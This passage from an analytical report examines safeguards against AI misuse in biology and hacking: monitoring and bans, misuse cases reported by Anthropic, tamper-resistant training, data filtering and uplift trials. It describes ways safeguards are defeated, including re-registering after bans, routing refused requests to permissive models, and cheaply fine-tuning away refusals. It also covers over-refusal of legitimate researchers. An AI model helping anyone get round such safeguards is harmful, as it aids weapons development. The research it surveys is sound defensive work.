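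The 99.4% figure also assumes that an attacker who is caught once cannot return. Suppose a banned attacker can come back under a new name. With a 5% chance of being caught on each request, the attacker gets an average of 19 answers before each ban, and so gets 100 answers after about five bans. If getting a new account takes a few days, the monitoring delays the project by a few weeks. The passport check is therefore at least as important to the plan as the monitoring.

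### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a partial test of the plan. It describes five cases of biologists using Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic does not claim that any of the biologists intended harm.

| Research | What the classifiers did | How the user had access |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus so that it spreads better and evades immunity, at a military institute | Blocked the grant application | Through a platform that got around Anthropic's regional blocks |
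| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, leaving only Anthropic's weakest | From a region where Anthropic offers no service |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Through a reseller account shared by more than a dozen customers |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms, with painkillers as a stated goal | Mostly allowed it | From a region where Anthropic offers no service |
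| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it | From a region where Anthropic offers no service |

Some of this evidence supports Greenblatt. In May 2026, investigators followed up one blocked request and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, so a single detection can reveal a great deal. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, leaving the kind of long record that the plan relies on. The classifiers also limited the help this researcher could get. Anthropic judges that its weakest models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas.

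The bans were much less effective. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new consumer accounts. The platform also reached Claude through a service with "zero data retention", where nobody stores the conversations, so investigators have little to monitor. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, as FAR.AI's argument about the weakest model predicts. A referral to the FBI also does little to deter a scientist who works for another government.

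The last three cases are a problem for any monitor, however accurate, because nothing in the text clearly marked the work as dangerous. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports, which looks suspicious but falls well short of proof. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm. It concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to verified users.

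This is close to Greenblatt's original proposal. None of the five cases involved a service with the plan's identity checks, so they count more against monitoring without those checks than against the plan as a whole. The plan is also meant to stop a small group of non-experts, whereas the users in these cases were working scientists, some with state support. None of the five cases involved an amateur terrorist, which is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic can only report the people it noticed.

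### When the model leaves the server

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans. OpenAI encrypts the stored copies of Astra, restricts who can access them, limits what can leave its network and watches for attempts to steal the weights. It tightened its controls on training and testing in 2026, after an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face revealed vulnerabilities. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, so the theft would not necessarily give terrorists access to them. But any further leak would, and the developer might never learn of it.

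Fine-tuning services, which let customers retrain a model on their own examples without receiving the weights, open a smaller gap. Retraining can weaken the model's refusals, but the developer can still filter its answers and close the customer's account. Greenblatt worries that a customer could give the model knowledge the monitoring models lack, so that they fail to detect a dangerous answer. The suggested remedy is to offer fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that fine-tuning access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

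Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to distillation by the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on had little to do with those subjects.

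### The researchers who get refused

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If biologists made up 1% of the traffic and received all of the refusals, the service would refuse 5% of their requests.

Tests on biology questions give similar figures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests still got a substantive answer. OpenAI reports that the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%.

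Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the answers are, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't know. It restricted a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. That precaution is reasonable if the danger is a pandemic, but it hinders scientists, including those working on vaccines.

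Verified access can let approved users do much of the legitimate work that safeguards would otherwise block. Defenders often need a working demonstration of an attack to find out whether a flaw in their software is serious. Astra completes 2.4% of such tasks for ordinary users and 92% for members of OpenAI's programme for defenders. But access can be difficult to get, especially for independent researchers in biology. Individuals can apply to the cybersecurity programme, while the biology programme is for organisations.

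Refusing too much can also make safeguards less effective. The developers of the chikungunya platform treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance to their customers and built a way around them. A scientist whose harmless project is refused likewise has a reason to switch to a more permissive model, and the developer with the most careful monitoring then no longer sees the work.

Good credentials also don't prove that research is harmless. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research and would have described their work that way on an application form.

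## Why do safeguards come off downloadable models, and can they be made to stay on?

An attacker has to get past several protections when a model runs on the developer's servers, but only the model's own refusals after downloading it, and can then change the model too. Developers sometimes publish filters along with the weights. Anyone can switch these filters off, but Tse and colleagues still consider them somewhat useful for preventing accidents and deterring unsophisticated users.

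### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model's refusals are stored in its weights, with no separate switch to turn them off. Further training can remove them because the model still contains the knowledge they were meant to withhold. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, training applied after the main run has persistently failed to change a model's knowledge deeply enough to stop further training from recovering it. An attacker who wants help with a virus can therefore train the model to stop refusing without having to teach it any virology.

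A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is weak enough that people sometimes break it by accident. A company that retrains a model on its own harmless documents can end up with one that refuses less often.

Deliberately removing a model's safeguards is quick and inexpensive, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which spending less than $200 cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1%. The same article reports a test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two of them were copies whose safety training someone had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

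### Three ideas for making safeguards stick

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the weights so that later retraining fails. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and three ideas recur in them.

One approach is to train against simulated tampering. The developer retrains the model on harmful material and measures how much of the harmful ability comes back, then adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would restore less of it. This is repeated many times. The best-known example is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), from 2024. Its developers said that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining, each step being one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

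Another approach disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful topics, which are patterns in the long lists of numbers that the network computes from text and uses in later layers. A method called RepNoise pushes the patterns for harmful questions toward random noise, so that further training has little to build on. Its developers reported that a model retrained on up to 10,000 harmful examples still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in their test. TAR does something similar before its simulated attacks begin.

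The most ambitious idea is a model that loses its general ability when someone alters it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method called SEAM. Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ the other way. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary, benign ones. A small step of harmful retraining then changes the benign loss by about

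$$-\eta \, (g_h \cdot g_b).$$

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. This makes $g_h \cdot g_b$ negative and the whole expression positive, so every step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the model stayed mostly harmless after light retraining and became unusable after heavy retraining, which they call a "no-win situation" for the attacker.

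That would be an excellent property if it held up, but the formula describes only small steps from the released weights, and the models had just 3 to 8 billion weights. The simulated attacker used other harmful examples from the same collection that the defence had trained on. A real attacker might use quite different data.

### What outside testers found

Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues looked for the best result confirmed by independent testers, and found resistance to only several hundred steps of retraining. One step can use many examples, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

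Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, show how such results come to look too good. They mostly repeated the inventors' own tests on the published TAR and RepNoise models. The original RepNoise test had no randomness, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues allowed ordinary randomness and ran each test five times. Under two conditions, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the same model with no defence.

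TAR did no better. Its inventors tested it with multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. They reported that two of three attacks did not raise the score and that the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of all three exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

Repeated attempts help an attacker, who can keep whichever one works. A defence that stops 80% of attempts has about an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten independent tries.

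The tests also missed side effects. One model trained with TAR appeared to have lost its dangerous knowledge, but it answered more than 45% of the questions testing that knowledge correctly when they were put in an ordinary chat format. A newer version fixed this but often produced gibberish in response to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. Its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did.

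Qi and colleagues want narrower claims from such work, though they don't conclude that it is worthless. The rating on a household safe, for example, may certify that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impregnable.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering. They tried many variations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They measured harm from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

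Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar scores, so size alone did not help.

Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that researchers had tried to make more resistant. The undefended version reached a worst score of 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the largest improvement, but the TAR version's general knowledge score had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. They did not test SEAM, but they did test SDD, which belongs to the same self-destructing family. On two of the three models, SDD left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level.

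The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. A method called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, though another model still scored 0.41 with it. Defences also helped somewhat against accidental loss of safeguards. After harmless retraining, the undefended Llama model scored 0.35 on average, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL. Protecting careless users is a reasonable goal, but evidence that a defence does this does not show that it can stop terrorists.

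TamperBench tested defences that make a model refuse harmful requests, not defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Its results are also limited because a convincing answer may be wrong. Few developers publish even a limited test of this kind before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it to cause harm.

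### What does a step cost?

Perhaps a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable, only expensive. To judge that, we need to turn steps into hours and dollars.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or part of one. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. That comes to

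$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A chip that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in just under nine hours. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, the bill is about $22. The table applies the same assumptions to other amounts of resistance, and to a model a hundred times larger.

| Steps the safeguard survives | Time on one chip, 6.9 billion weights | Cost | Cost for a model 100 times larger |
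|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16 minutes | under $1 | $66 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 hours | $11 | $1,100 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 hours | $22 | $2,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 37 days | $2,200 | $220,000 |

These figures are rough and leave out failed attempts and the difficulty of coordinating many chips, which a very large model requires. Even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion much. Going from several hundred steps to 10,000 is a big scientific advance, but on a small model it costs the attacker less than a restaurant meal. On the larger model, the $2,200 cost might deter an impulsive teenager, but not a group that is already paying for equipment and premises.

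The bottom row looks more useful, since most lone attackers can't afford $220,000, but no defence has come anywhere near lasting a million steps in outside tests. In practice, only the first person to remove the safeguard has to pay, because stripped copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, some large open-weight models have lost their safeguards within days of release.

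This means that adding a dollar to the cost of an attack protects a downloadable model much less than a closed one. An attacker who spends $14,000 to jailbreak a closed model may have to start again when the developer fixes the weakness, but spending the same sum to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model produces a copy that works indefinitely, for anyone. A high cost protects best when whoever pays it keeps the stripped copy private, as a government might.

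### Data, skill and lost quality

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the real bottleneck for an attacker could be good training material rather than computing time. It concedes that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 can almost certainly run thousands more. WMDP, a set of fairly harmless stand-in documents and questions about weapons, cost more than $200,000 to make. Material on real weapons could be harder to assemble and would need experts.

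The difficulty of obtaining training data is a serious obstacle to teaching a model something it doesn't know, but it matters little when the model already has the knowledge and has been trained not to share it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker may not have to collect them. Data for teaching a model new knowledge may also be getting easier to obtain. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites work that used answers from models with their safeguards on as training data for harmful abilities. That fits Anthropic's finding that a model trained on Claude's answers could help with dangerous tasks. Data can also be copied as easily as weights, so the work of assembling it falls mainly on whoever does it first.

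Skill is a better barrier, particularly for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. The Combating Terrorism Center calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because one competent operator could run a copy without safeguards as an online service for anyone with an account. Such a service would be easier to find and stop than a copy on a private disk, unless its host country declined to act.

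Finally, removing safeguards may make a model less capable. The same article says that stripped models can perform measurably worse, and that removal is uncertain at the largest scale. TamperBench partly supports this. When Hossain and colleagues aimed only for harmfulness, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, so a clumsy attacker can end up with a compliant but useless model. But the headline results count only attacks that kept at least 90% of the original score, and every model still failed. A loss too small to matter in a knowledge test might still matter a great deal over months of laboratory troubleshooting, but nobody seems to have measured that.

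### Are there hard limits?

Casper and colleagues hold that enough retraining undoes any safeguard, which is hard to dispute because the attacker can change every weight. In the extreme case, the attacker overwrites all of them, which amounts to building a new model. But building a leading model is so expensive that safeguards could in principle give extremely strong protection, though known defences are far weaker than this limit allows.

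Two mathematical results suggest that getting closer to the ceiling will be difficult. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that slow retraining. All ten earlier defences it compared failed under ordinary retraining once the testers varied the retraining settings. The paper's own method withstood the standard attacks, including on a model with 20 billion weights, and left the model's normal performance almost unchanged.

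They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo the defence, along with a broad class of similar methods. The attacker has to enlarge the model, which takes extra work in proportion to the added size. But that work grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, which favours the attacker, since squaring the strength only roughly doubles the extra work. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future defences must do something other than slow training down. A self-destructing model might qualify, since it aims to spoil the result of training rather than delay it, although SDD's performance in TamperBench is discouraging.

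*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can give identical answers and contain the same information, yet relearn a harmful task at very different speeds. A developer therefore can't certify that a model resists tampering just by showing that later training or data filtering has removed the dangerous information. One extreme example is a simple mathematical model that has no information about the task but recovers the ability in one step. The example is artificial and doesn't show that real models would recover so fast. The result rules out one kind of proof, which leaves developers relying on the sort of tests that Qi and colleagues found easy to get wrong.

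Some researchers hope to escape these limits by encrypting the weights or locking a model to particular hardware, so that nobody can run or change it without authorisation. Tse and colleagues consider this promising in principle but note that nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model. One version, which runs the model on encrypted inputs, is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times more. Casper and colleagues add that an encrypted or hardware-locked model would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because users could not run it independently.

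## Can a model be kept from learning what is dangerous?

Safety training and tamper-resistant training both start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, whereas data filtering is meant to keep the model from ever learning it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. They also found that in one case an attacker could undo it for less than $80.

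### Why missing knowledge is hard to put back

A little retraining can remove a model's refusals on every subject at once, because refusing is a single behavior. Missing knowledge is harder to restore because it consists of many separate facts. An attacker has to find text that contains them, and teaching the model one fact about a virus doesn't teach it the others.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared two ways of keeping a model from using dangerous knowledge. One model had read dangerous biology in training, and they had then applied circuit breaking to it, a method that scrambles the patterns a network forms when it processes harmful text. For the other model, they had filtered that material out of the training data. They then retrained both on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The first model's protection quickly wore off, while the filtered model's score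 on dangerous biology stayed the same. The articles can't have taught the first model the biology, or the filtered one would have learned it too, so the first model still had the knowledge after circuit breaking.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern with medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for weapons. They compared filtering with unlearning, which is training that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. When they retrained the models on medical text, the unlearned model recovered most of its lost ability almost at once, while the filtered models recovered gradually.

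Removing individual medical words and phrases, wherever they occurred, made the models much harder to restore than removing whole medical documents. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text as for the unlearned model when words and phrases had been removed, but only 1.5 times as much when whole documents had been. Whole-document filtering misses dangerous passages in documents about something else, and models can learn a surprising amount from these passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

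### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

Training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so people can't check them all, and having a large language model read every one would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore divided the work between a simple word search and a small classifier.

A language model drew up the list of search terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to bioweapons. A program then searched the training data for those terms, and about 92% of the training documents contained too few of them to need further checking. The classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then judged whether each remaining document was about dangerous biology or only used some of the same words, as an article on food hygiene might. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

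For the main part of training, O'Brien and colleagues were stricter and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. They accepted losing a lot of ordinary biology in order to miss less of the dangerous kind. In one version of the model, they used the classifier in the final phase of training to keep harmless documents that the word search had flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP's stand-in questions on biology. Multiple-choice scores can mislead, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which they never show the model the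 options side by side and instead measure the probability it assigns to each answer.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version, and as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, or two passes through the 24,453 documents, better than the other defences did. The improvement was more than tenfold, though Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack still costs only about $50.

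O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further than filtering. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. They expected this to make the real facts harder to learn, but it often raised the model's score. They suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Two other projects try to improve on filtering by using the excluded text. *DETER* (2026) tests whether a model becomes harder to retrain if its developer repeatedly suppresses the dangerous subject during pretraining. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network, so that the developer can delete that part before release and keep the complete model for approved researchers. So far the method has worked in models with at most 254 million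 weights, on subjects such as Spanish.

### When the model can look things up

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering still works when someone supplies the missing text. They wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models each question with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered the questions well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this because it interferes with how a model processes text about dangerous biology, whatever its source. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

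An agent that can search the web doesn't need the user to supply the text. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether it can search. If the dangerous knowledge is online, filtering the training data may only mean that the agent has to look it up.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool probably adds little in such cases, because the user could have searched for the same page. That is convincing when the user needs one fact, but less so when a model guides an amateur through months of work, which is the kind of help that worries Dario Amodei. An amateur may not know which paper matters, whether its method applies, or why an experiment failed.

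However, it doesn't follow that a filtered model could give that help. The questions in the experiment were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so they tested little more than reading comprehension. Working out why an experiment failed requires background knowledge from many papers. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, or about 160 documents of average length for the WMDP collection. An agent would have to choose those 160 from tens of thousands, and choosing well requires some of the knowledge that the filter removed.

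To settle the matter, someone would have to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same web access and compare them on a long project. O'Brien and colleagues could not do this because they had not trained their models to work as agents. If the filtered model did nearly as well, filtering would protect only knowledge that is not online.

Keeping the most dangerous data off the public web would make it harder to look up or use to retrain a model. Maiwald and colleagues find some support for this in protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins rather than from ordinary text. Their models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting its proteins. But they note that most of the relevant protein data is already public, so restrictions would mainly protect what scientists have yet to publish.

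The same weakness can be useful to the developer of a closed model, who can filter the training data for everyone and then give verified scientists access to a database of the removed material. This would serve much the same purpose as the separate biology model in Ryan Greenblatt's plan, without a second training run.

### Why filtering fails in some models

The most important failure of data filtering was in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering and found it ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it.

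The filter's breadth may be part of the explanation. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works better on whole fields of science or engineering than on narrow topics. If a developer removes papers on one dangerous technique but leaves the rest of virology, the model can still learn most of the related material. *Deep Ignorance* instead discarded almost anything that looked like the subject.

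Filtering training data also works poorly against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into toxic answers, perhaps because they had less chance to learn what toxicity is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that abuse requires few facts, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents.

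A model ignorant of a subject might also be bad at refusing questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with individual medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed could barely distinguish the two kinds of question. Filtering out individual words can therefore work together with refusal training.

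Another possible cause is the amount of text that a large model reads. Suppose that one token in a thousand is dangerous and that a filter catches 99% of them. Then 5.5 million dangerous tokens would get through in a training run of 550 billion tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and 200 million would get through in a run of 20 trillion. The larger figure exceeds the roughly 150 million tokens in the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. A filter that works in a small experiment could therefore fail in a commercial model even if it is just as accurate.

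In experiments so far, however, filtering has worked better as models grew. Rathi and Radford found this with models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, training the larger ones on more text. Their largest model with word-level filtering was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the figure was one-thirtieth. They also found that a developer can make up for an inaccurate classifier by setting it to remove more text, though this also removes more harmless text.

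Maiwald and colleagues found that, in protein models trained without viral proteins, the cost of restoring the lost ability also rose with model size. It increased about nine- to sixteenfold between 150 million and 650 million weights, and another three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion. Restoring the largest model still cost no more than $79. The cost would have to keep rising at roughly that rate, up to models hundreds of times larger, before it became a serious obstacle to anyone with a laboratory.

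### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI published the results of filtering one of the most capable open-weight models, this time for hacking rather than biology. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. NIST, the US standards agency, had already found K3 better at exploiting software flaws than the previous best open-weight model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

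As Moonshot scaled up training, its model kept getting better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

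Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with its usual protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for K3 and for a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

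| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 48 points over K3 with the cuts and would have risen by 57 without them, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. It also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that offers little protection when an attacker who fails against one program can try another.

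The filtering left a great deal of relevant knowledge and skill in place. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so filtering the later stages of training came too late to affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. The general programming tasks also taught the model to read unfamiliar code, form theories about how it behaves and test them, which is most of what the exploit test requires.

Further training could almost certainly restore the missing 9.5 points, because Moonshot's unfiltered version reached 90.5% with the same kind of training. This would be much harder for an outsider than training away refusals, because it requires security exercises and enough chips to run reinforcement learning on a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show what this would cost, but few attackers would have a reason to pay for it when they can download DeepSeek's model for free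 and get a higher score.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing weights that push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The filtering made a difference by a similar standard, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by almost five points and the released one did not, but it did not make K3.1 Pro weak at hacking. Maier calls this comparison of the model with and without filtering rare and suggests asking other developers for the same figures, which would at least show whether their filters do any better.

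### Biology and hacking

Filtering had much less effect on K3.1 Pro than on the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The late start explains some of the difference, but the subject probably matters too.

Dangerous biology can be separated fairly well, but not completely, from the rest of what a model does. O'Brien and colleagues discarded a twelfth of their training documents with no measurable loss of general ability. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data and saw only a slight drop in biology and none in other sciences. Filtering biology mostly affects medical researchers, and a lawyer or a programmer would never notice the difference. For example, one WMDP question is about which viruses are good at carrying new genes into cells, which people who work on gene therapy need to know to treat patients.

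Hacking is much more entangled with useful work. Programmers trying to fix a flaw and attackers trying to exploit it look for the same flaw in the same code. A filter strict enough to make a model bad at hacking would probably have to remove much of what the model learns about debugging, networks and operating systems, and customers pay for those skills. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. The example of K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering can limit them, but only a little.

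Memorised facts also matter less in hacking, because an attacker can usually give the model the program it is supposed to break, as Moonshot did in its test. The model can work out the rest from there, and filtering its training data doesn't remove information the attacker supplies.

Filtering works best against biological attacks, which is fortunate because Amodei considers defence hardest there. But a developer can't cite success with biology as evidence that filtering will also make a model safe to publish in other respects.

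### Could a stronger model work out what the filter removed?

A capable model might reconstruct missing knowledge from the harmless text that remains. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models combined scattered pieces of training data into general conclusions. They ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from filtered data, and note that no theory yet predicts which abilities a given dataset will produce.

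Whether filtering training data works probably depends on the kind of knowledge being removed. Virologists had to run experiments to learn which mutations help a particular virus spread. A model that has never seen the results could suggest candidates but could not determine which ones work. General laboratory technique, planning and the diagnosis of failed experiments are easier for a model to learn despite filtering, because harmless biology texts are full of them. As models improve, filtering may therefore keep specific results out of a model long after it has stopped limiting the general competence needed to use them.

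In the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, protein models reconstructed little of what was removed. When the researchers removed some virus families from the training data, the models got worse at predicting those families' proteins and did not recover that ability by learning from the remaining families. Larger models didn't close the gap either. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only about a third as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

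Another of their results is less reassuring. They retrained a filtered model with 3 billion weights using only measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral mutations and that of the original unfiltered model. The same retraining also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. But the filtered model still became more capable, which is what matters to an attacker, and the retraining required no forbidden data.

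Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model in any of these filtering experiments, so the results are weak evidence about what a frontier model could infer. A frontier model can also learn by trying things out. It can attack a program on its own machine and see within seconds whether the attack worked, so with enough computing power it could relearn hacking without the text that the developer removed. It can't do the same with a biological virus unless someone runs the experiments.

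## How much does an unguarded model add to what an attacker can already do?

Anyone with enough computing power can run a capable model that refuses almost nothing. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do. Researchers estimate uplift in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers a fixed set of questions on its own. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 at explaining why experiments had gone wrong, even in the experts' own specialties. But experts wrote those questions and knew which details to include. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask, or may not notice that the answer is wrong.

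An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, so its results reflect the mistakes they make in using it. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark, calls such trials the direct test of the threats that biological safeguards are meant to prevent. However, the organisers choose the tasks and supply the equipment. A real attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid the police and deliver the weapon, but can take longer than any trial and recruit people who know more than the volunteers.

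### The laboratory trial

The largest trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques used to build a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

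The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring what an unguarded model adds. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no instructions, so they had to work out which procedures to follow and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

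Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives results for each of five tasks, from handling small amounts of liquid accurately to producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
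|---|---|---|
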